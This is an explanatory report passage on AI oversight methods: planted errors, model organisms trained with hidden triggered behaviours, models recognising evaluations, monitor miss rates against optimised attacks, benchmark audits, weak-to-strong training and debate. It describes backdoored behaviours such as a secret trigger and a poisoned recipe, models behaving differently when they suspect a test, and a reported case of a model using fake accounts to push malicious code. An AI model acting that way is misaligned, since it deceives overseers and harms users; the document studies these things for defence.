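The cleanest remedy is to run the tool for a while without showing doctors its predictions, then compare the stored predictions with what happens under ordinary care. After the hospital adopts the tool, it could hide a random share of the warnings and compare outcomes, but it can't ethically do this once there is good reason to think the warnings save lives. When the stakes are lower, as in predicting which customers will cancel a subscription, hiding some predictions is easy to justify.

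### Planted errors

An overseer who can't wait for outcomes can plant errors and quickly measure how well a reviewer finds them. Known-answer items test human raters in the same way, and the method also works for model judges and whole review procedures.

In an influential early example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as though they had found it in a review. This provided training examples and a test with known answers. The researchers also tested the critic on naturally occurring bugs that earlier human reviewers had noticed in ChatGPT's code.

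The critic models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' criticisms to the human ones 63% of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

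These models are long out of date, but using two sets of bugs is still a good design. The answers for the inserted bugs were certain, and the natural bugs showed whether the skill carried over. However, the natural set contained only bugs that a person had already noticed, so it left out any that were too obscure for the earlier reviewers.

**Error seeding** is an old method for estimating how many bugs remain in a program by planting known ones. Its accuracy depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble natural ones. Suppose engineers plant 20 bugs, and a reviewer finds 15 of them (75%) along with 30 natural ones. If natural bugs are equally easy to find, there were 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them, and 10 remain. If the reviewer finds only half of the natural bugs, there were 60, and 30 remain. The counts fit either possibility, so they can't show whether planted and natural bugs are equally easy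 to find.

An overseer can instead use real errors from the past. Software projects keep a history of the bugs they have fixed, so the overseer can restore the version from before a fix and ask the reviewer to find the bug. Anthropic's study of logic bugs used historical bugs to compare ways of searching with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Like the natural set in the CriticGPT study, a project's history includes only the bugs that somebody found. A model may also have seen the fix in its training data.

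### Planted behaviours

Researchers now plant faults in models as well as in documents and code. They train a model to have a hidden trait, then test whether an auditing method can detect it. They call such a model a **model organism**, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) made eight versions of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, for *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. Seven had a hidden behaviour, and the eighth was a control without one. To make one version switch to French, they took 500 ordinary instructions, put a rare marker in front of 150 and translated the replies to those into French. The trained model answers in English unless a prompt contains the marker. Another version gives safe recipes, but adds a poisonous ingredient when someone asks for fish. Someone chatting with either model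 could easily miss the hidden behaviour.

They used these models to compare two methods of getting a model to describe its own behaviour. Both add a small trained component to the model and ask it general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. The existing method, Introspection Adapters, trains one component on many models with known traits and reuses it on new models. Its success rate ranged from 100% on some traits to zero on others. Where it failed, over 95% of the time it described a behaviour the model did not have. An auditor who had tested it on only one of the easy traits would have trusted those false reports.

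Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new component for each model, using that model's training data. It detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false reports. This is encouraging, but they chose the behaviours used to compare the methods, and outside auditors often can't get a model's training data. A single control also gives little idea of how often either method would flag a harmless model.

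The scoring still depends on opinion, because the researchers wrote a one-sentence description of each trait and a language model judged whether the audited model's report matched it. The description may also be incomplete, because training can have unintended effects. Models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become harmful in unrelated ways. If an auditing method correctly reports one of these side effects, the scorer may wrongly mark it as false.

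It is also unclear how closely a trait that researchers plant with a few hundred examples resembles one that develops over months of ordinary training. How researchers produce a behaviour can change the result. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they had optimised the planted behaviour to escape notice.

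Planted traits are therefore useful for ruling methods out. A method that can't find a simple trait planted by researchers probably shouldn't be the main check on a model whose faults are unknown. Success on planted traits is weaker evidence, but it is more convincing when the traits are varied and a separate team plants them without telling the auditors what they are.

### Systems that recognise a test

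A planted situation is informative only if the system behaves in it as it would elsewhere. In 2015, for example, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Researchers had already measured much higher emissions from the same cars on the road.

Language models often notice that a scenario looks artificial. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

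*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from **evaluation invariance**, which means behaving the same way with or without that awareness. A model could suspect a test every time and still be invariant. Anthropic's audits give some reason to doubt that its models are. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded from readings of the model's internal activity that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

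That gap makes good results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in testing because they were better trained or because they recognized the test.

Runs in which a model shows no suspicion of being tested provide little evidence when there are so few of them. If a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of 500 runs, 20 are left. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could be as high as about 14%. Those 20 runs may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

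A better experiment gives the model several versions of the same task, some with obvious signs of a test and some without, and compares how it behaves. Building test cases from real work also removes some of the artificial details that reveal a test. An overseer can also review a random sample of what the system does in ordinary use, as the researchers did with cars on the road. But the researchers could measure exhaust gases directly, while someone reviewing a chatbot's ordinary answers has no comparable instrument and no planted errors to count, so they must find another way to establish which answers are wrong.

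## Checking the standard itself for mistakes

Tests, answer keys and expert labels all contain mistakes, and these matter more as systems improve. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 5 of them. A system that can answer 60% of questions correctly will lose marks on about 43, only 5 of them because of errors in the key. A system that can answer 98% correctly will lose marks on about 7, including the same 5, so most of the apparent failures an overseer studies will be errors in the key.

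### How to run an audit

An audit of a standard has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of items, and add the items on which systems disagree with the standard.
2. Have reviewers work out their own answers before they see the recorded answer or the system's.
3. Sort each apparent failure into a **system error**, a **grader error** (the grader rejected a right answer) or a **faulty standard** (the reference answer is wrong, or the question has no single answer).
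4. Repair the faulty items, or remove them if no fair repair exists.
5. Publish the result as a new version with a list of changes.
6. Rescore every system on that version.

Checking disputed items finds the most mistakes per hour of work, but only checking a random sample or every item gives an error rate for the whole standard. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked all 275 items in one set that tests whether models can translate sentences into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42.5% of them. Leading models scored 11 to 23 points higher when graded against the corrected answers.

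Reviewers need to make their own judgment before seeing the recorded answer because people tend to adopt the answers they are shown, as the crowd workers did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* A reviewer who starts from the recorded answer may look for a reading of the question that makes that answer right.

A grading error can make a model look ignorant until someone reads its raw output. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark whose software cut off each reply at the first line break. One model reached a line break while still reasoning, so the grader received empty answers. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Auditors can make the same kind of mistake. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that its own software could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong.

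Repairing flawed items can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models rewrote flawed questions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated check found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. Repaired items therefore need as careful a review as the originals.

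Scores on the old version of a standard are not comparable with scores on the new one. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected a test of whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. It publishes each version as a fixed file with a digital fingerprint, so anyone can confirm which version a result came from. Every system has to be rescored after a correction, because the ranking can change. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which corrections changed the ranking.

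### OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. In each task, the model gets a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the project's programmers fixed the problem. The model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

OpenAI knew that some of these tests were bad. In 2024 it had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed independently by three software engineers, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then widely used this set to report progress. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks.

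OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test for the program pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentioned. A correct fix that used any other name failed.
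- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the model had not been asked to do. In one, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests covered all three, but the task description mentioned only one.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model had trouble with, and bad tests are one cause of trouble, so the 59.4% is not the error rate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is not far above the best score at the time.

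Three experts had reviewed each task without finding these flaws. A reviewer who reads only the test may not notice that it requires a particular name, but the requirement is probably much easier to notice once a correct program has failed because of it.

Flawed tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

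Later that year OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then examined. In the first group, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The second group was five engineers who reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

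This audit followed the procedure more closely than the first, but it still left out a random sample. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks than either group found. The engineers also had a reason to expect faults, because they saw only flagged tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have addressed both problems.

Models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 unbroken, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the group that used agents. Removing broken tasks could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

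### The physics audit

Physicists who use language models in their work often find them better than their benchmark scores suggest. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale, had faculty and graduate researchers examine six benchmarks to find out why. On four of them, they reviewed answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the benchmark had marked wrong.

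| Benchmark | Failures audited | Faulty question or reference answer | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The first three benchmarks took their questions from public sources such as exercises and exams. On these, 148 of the 152 failures were not caused by model errors. Many of the grader errors came from programs that could not recognise a correct answer written in a different form. For the tension in a rope around three balls, the model gave P/(3√6) and the reference was the equivalent √6P/18, but the grader gave the model's answer no credit.

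HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, for which experts wrote difficult new questions. Most of its faults were in the questions and reference answers. One reference answer was −√2, although the question asked for a ratio that can't be negative. The expert who wrote it had made an arithmetic mistake in the last line, and the right answer was 2 − √2. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics, averaged over four attempts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

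Ansari and colleagues used a better procedure on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and other dense matter. Experts reviewed every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and outlined their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on nearly the same questions. This is stronger evidence that the model could do the physics, though each question had only one reviewer.

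The sixth benchmark, CritPt, also had a large gap between its published score, 32.3% on 70 problems, and its corrected one. The auditors had no access to the official solutions, so they worked out their own for 56 of the problems. The model scored 82.6% on those 56 before any questions were repaired, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after repairs. Most of the gap therefore came from how the answers were obtained and graded, or from which problems the auditors covered. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% with those corrections, which makes the auditors' high score more credible.

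### What happens when people audit only the failures

For the four benchmarks in the table, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which the model had failed every attempt in a separate run. The model had one attempt per question on two of the benchmarks and up to five on the others. They removed the faulty questions and then retested the models with a better grader. Auditing only failed questions saved a lot of expert time, but it can push the corrected score too high because faulty questions that the model passed stay in the benchmark.

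Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and 20 of them have a wrong reference answer. A model answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, so its true accuracy is 75%.

| | Questions | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question, model right | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Sound question, model wrong | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong reference answer | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The original score is 65%, ten points below the true 75%. Auditors now review only the 35 failures. They remove the 16 questions with a wrong reference answer and give the model credit for the 5 answers that the grader rejected by mistake. The model now has 70 marks out of 84, or 83%, which is eight points too high because the auditors corrected every mistake that lowered the score and none of the 10 that raised it. An audit of all 100 questions would give the true score, 60 out of 80.

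This is the same problem as giving biopsies only to women with suspicious mammograms, and it has the same remedy. The auditors should check a random sample of the answers marked right. In this example, a sample of 20 would contain about three wrong answers.

For the real benchmarks, we can calculate how much of the increase could come from removing questions alone. Suppose the model had scored nothing on the removed questions before the audit. All its marks would then have come from the remaining questions, so dividing those marks by the number of remaining questions gives the highest score that removal could produce.

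| Benchmark | Original score | Highest score from removal alone | Published corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removing questions explains only about four points of the increase, and the better grader must account for most of the rest. On HLE-Physics, removal could explain the whole increase. Removing questions with wrong reference answers was right, but the 78.7% score covers only the 116 questions that remain of the original 202. If the other 86 were repaired, the model's score on the full set would fall between 45%, if it failed them all, and 88%, if it got them all right. Ansari and colleagues note that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly despite the wrong reference answers. Both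 this and the CMT-Benchmark result point towards the upper end of that range.

The reviewers of these four benchmarks also read an AI-written preliminary review of each case, so their judgements were not independent of AI. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 (28.6%), which a third review then settled. In most of these, both reviewers excused the model and disagreed only on whether the grader or the question was at fault. In 22 cases, they disagreed on whether the model was at fault. Thirteen of those were on HLE-Physics, where the final count of model errors was only 8, so that count depends heavily on how the third reviewers decided.

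Undeserved passes are common enough to be worth looking for. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which many programs passed the SWE-bench tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. *Auditing the Audit* describes a benchmark that always listed the right answer first. A model scored 100% on it in an early run, apparently helped by a preference for the first option.

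Mistakes in records that nobody checks can also cause most of the bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compared a language model's labels for 350 LinkedIn records with a careful blind reading. The records that the model had wrongly left unflagged accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, although the 90% interval was wide, at 58% to 99%. An audit of only the flagged records would have missed these errors.

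*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. This compromise takes little work, but the extremes may not resemble the questions in between, so it can't replace a random sample.

### Finding suspect labels without checking everything

When a benchmark has thousands of items, reviewers need to decide which to check first. The simplest sign of a possible mistake is that several models give the same answer and it differs from the recorded one.

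Berriche and colleagues searched for wrong answers in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions by flagging those where most of the models disagreed with the recorded answer. This flagged 1,140 questions. An automated checker with a search tool examined 998 of them, confirmed 238 errors (23.8%) and judged the recorded answer correct in 653 cases (65.4%). The 23.8% applies only to the flagged questions that were examined, not to the benchmarks as a whole. The method also can't find errors that most of the models agree with.

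**Item response theory**, a method that exam designers use to study questions and students together, takes account of which models disagree. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and about 21,000 items. They describe the probability that a model's answer matches the recorded one as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a controls how steeply. The probability is c for very weak models and d for very strong ones.

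If the recorded answer is right, stronger models should match it more often, so d should be near 1. If it is wrong, stronger models should match it less often, so d should be near 0. For example, with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.4, the two cases look like this:

| Model's ability | Chance of a match if d = 1 | Chance of a match if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 47% | 35% |
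| Average | 70% | 20% |
| One standard deviation above average | 93% | 5% |

For each item, Land and Bikel fit the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, letting a, b and c vary each time. The item's score is the difference in how well the two curves fit the models' answers, and reviewers start with the items that most favour d = 0. This helps to separate wrong labels from hard questions, because strong models may fail a very hard question, but weak models should not usually do better on it.

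Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, excluding those on which both answers were reasonable. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label gave 91.5%, so a project without a statistician loses little precision. A large panel matters more, since precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models but 71% with only seven.

Checking 21,000 items by hand was impractical, so these figures depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but this can't rule out mistakes that the whole panel shares with it. Land and Bikel also point out that the method can't distinguish a wrong label from a difficult question on which weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. This may be why it flagged 6 of 165 questions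 from GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose answers experts had checked. A flag is a reason to review an item, but isn't enough on its own to justify changing the label.

Once reviewers have confirmed which labels are wrong, they can use them to look for memorisation, because a model that has learned a benchmark's answers will tend to repeat its mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score chatbot replies, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged on tests of this skill, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or it may have the same tendency that produced them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* found less sign of memorisation in GPT-5.5, which gained 190 marks and lost 5 when 211 labels were corrected, whereas a model repeating the old answers would have done worse.

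### Models that correct the labels used to judge models

Most of these methods use models to choose which labels to check, and some also use them to decide which labels are wrong. If the models being tested make the same mistake as the correcting model, the "corrected" standard will contain that mistake and their scores will rise.

Mistakes are especially hard to rule out when the labels record preferences. HH-RLHF is a large collection of people's choices between two chatbot replies. To look for bad labels in it, Song, Watson and colleagues (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026) showed a model one labelled pair and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the recorded choice in a similar pair. They flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs because their results were unusual. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with a similar pair that seemed to contradict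 it and judge which labels were wrong.

Gemini rejected the human labels on 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of a random sample, so flagging did help to find labels it would reject. If Gemini was right about the random sample, people chose the wrong reply nearly one time in five, but its verdicts may just reflect different preferences. When Song and colleagues also used models from two other companies, all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs.

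Three other models disagreed with the human choice on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of those that Gemini had flagged as errors. Some of those human choices were surely mistakes, such as preferring harmful instructions to a safe refusal. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models might also agree because they learned similar preferences in training. Their better evidence comes from a test against the original human labels, which nobody had adjusted to suit a model. A model trained on the repaired data matched 68.96% of these labels, compared with 68.45% for a model trained on the unrepaired data. The gain is small and comes from one training run for each model.

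In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve models. According to the answer key, all twelve got the same 107 questions wrong, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the key. It saw only the question, the options and the recorded answer, and it had to choose its own answer before judging the recorded one. A second reviewer was instructed to defend the key, and a recorded answer flagged as wrong counted as an error only if that reviewer conceded.

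| Questions audited | Number | Flags that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 |
| Disputed among the four best models | 445 | 60 |
| Random sample of those that all twelve got right | 60 | 0 |

Having a reviewer defend the key is a good precaution against hasty corrections. The result in the last row offers limited reassurance, because twelve models had already agreed with the recorded answer to every question in that group, so a thirteenth was likely to agree too. If the key and the models are both out of date about a treatment, this audit will not find the error. The reviewer called only 18 of the recorded answers plainly wrong among the 65 surviving flags in the first row. Most of the others were ambiguous or had an equally good alternative. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no clinicians review the flags, and they describe the questions as needing review.

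Checking a standard with several copies of one model can miss mistakes that the copies share. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) notes that its five automated reviewers all used the same model, so a majority vote would not catch a medical scoring rule that the model misread. Requiring different models to agree is safer, though they may still share errors. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic language models, removed the 5.3% of test items that all three of its model judges flagged. One item gave the number of NATO members as 15, when there are now 32. Anyone can look up that number, and the paper published the removed items so that others can check the less obvious cases.

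For questions that need expertise, people have to do some of the checking. Clinicians could review a mixture of flagged and unflagged questions from the medical exams without knowing which were flagged or how any model had answered. Their verdicts on the flagged questions would show how often the model auditor was right to object. Their verdicts on the unflagged questions would show how many errors it had missed, provided those questions were drawn at random from the whole exam and not just from the ones every model had answered correctly.

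## Overseeing work that reviewers cannot check unaided

Clinicians can audit a medical exam because they know the subject well enough to tell when the answer key is wrong. For some work, no reviewer has that knowledge. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, people can still label it "safe" or "unsafe", but they will miss faults they don't know enough to recognise. Adding reviewers or applying statistical corrections won't help if everyone misses the same faults, and there may be no test or recorded outcome to use instead.

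Research on supervising such work goes by the name **scalable oversight**. It has produced several methods, and the evidence for them is mixed.

### Hiding a known answer

Nobody can score reviewers on questions that have no known answer. Researchers therefore pick questions that experts can answer, give them to people who can't, and let those people consult a model. The experts' answers stay hidden until scoring. This design is called **sandwiching** because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

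*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built a research programme around the idea. In an inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. Later studies often simplify the design by replacing the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with a weak model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps people in both roles. Users who can't fully specify or check a piece of software direct a strong model, and an expert who took no part in the work scores how close the result is to what the users wanted.

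The final version of a method, like a judge's instructions, needs testing on new questions, because the revisions in the outer loop may work only on the questions whose hidden answers guided them.

### Weak-to-strong training

Instead of helping the reviewers, a developer can train a strong model on their flawed labels and hope that it does better than they did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human reviewers:

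1. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels, and had it label new items.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The result is the **performance gap recovered**, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR. A high PGR does not guarantee high accuracy. If the copy trained on correct labels were right only 70% of the time, a student with a PGR of 1 would still be wrong 30% of the time.

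A student can outperform its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, in which case the labels only need to indicate which task to do. But it may also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of 0.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports experiments that trained a version of GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the weaker model's labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots,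 models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

More recent work has found better methods and clearer limits. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small program learned to predict which of the supervisor's labels were reliable, and students trained only on those labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. However, the program had to be trained on a small set of trusted labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found smaller improvements when the gap in ability between supervisor and student was wider, which is a bad sign for supervising systems far more capable than us. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, and the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of them.

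Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in automating this research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days inventing and testing training methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.97. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning earlier methods.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but managed only 0.47 on code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but performance improved by only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper lists it with a PGR of 0.78. The researchers suspect that they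 made poor use of Sonnet's knowledge, and they tried only one method. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct labels. The final method learned from weak labels alone, but the agents relied heavily on the server's scores to find it. Developers would not have such scores when supervising a system that nobody can check.

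Part of any gain depends on the supervisor having information that the student lacks. Goel and colleagues compared 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's. If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar, this source of improvement will shrink.

### Debate

In **debate**, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. If false claims are harder to defend than to expose, a judge who could not have found the correct answer alone may still recognise it.

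In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Over three rounds, each debater defended its assigned answer and quoted the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers ran **consultancy**, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

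| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. Both results fit the theory. But the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story, and the verified quotations made up for much of that. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotations, a debater could invent a different plot.

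Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with model judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on mathematics, logic and other tasks with no text hidden from the judge, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with the judge alone is more important, because consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

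Those models are now well out of date, but experiments with newer ones have also had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and visual logic problems whose solutions a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, and a critic, which was free to agree, commented on it. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with hearing the proposer alone.

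| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. According to Elasky and colleagues, a pairing succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gives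 most of the benefit for less money.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used human judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

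The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 67%. Debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but this experiment can't establish that it made them more accurate than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised the final accuracy to 65.3%.

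Model judges scored much higher before debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems by a weaker judge recovered 45% of the performance gap when a critic took part. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead had two strong models work together on resolving their disagreements, and the judge was more accurate than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

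### Help from a model

The simplest method lets reviewers question the model, read its explanations or look things up before they decide. To show that the method works, a study must find that reviewers with this help do better than both reviewers without it and the model alone. Doing better than unaided reviewers is weak evidence by itself, because reviewers can improve by copying a model that knows more than they do.

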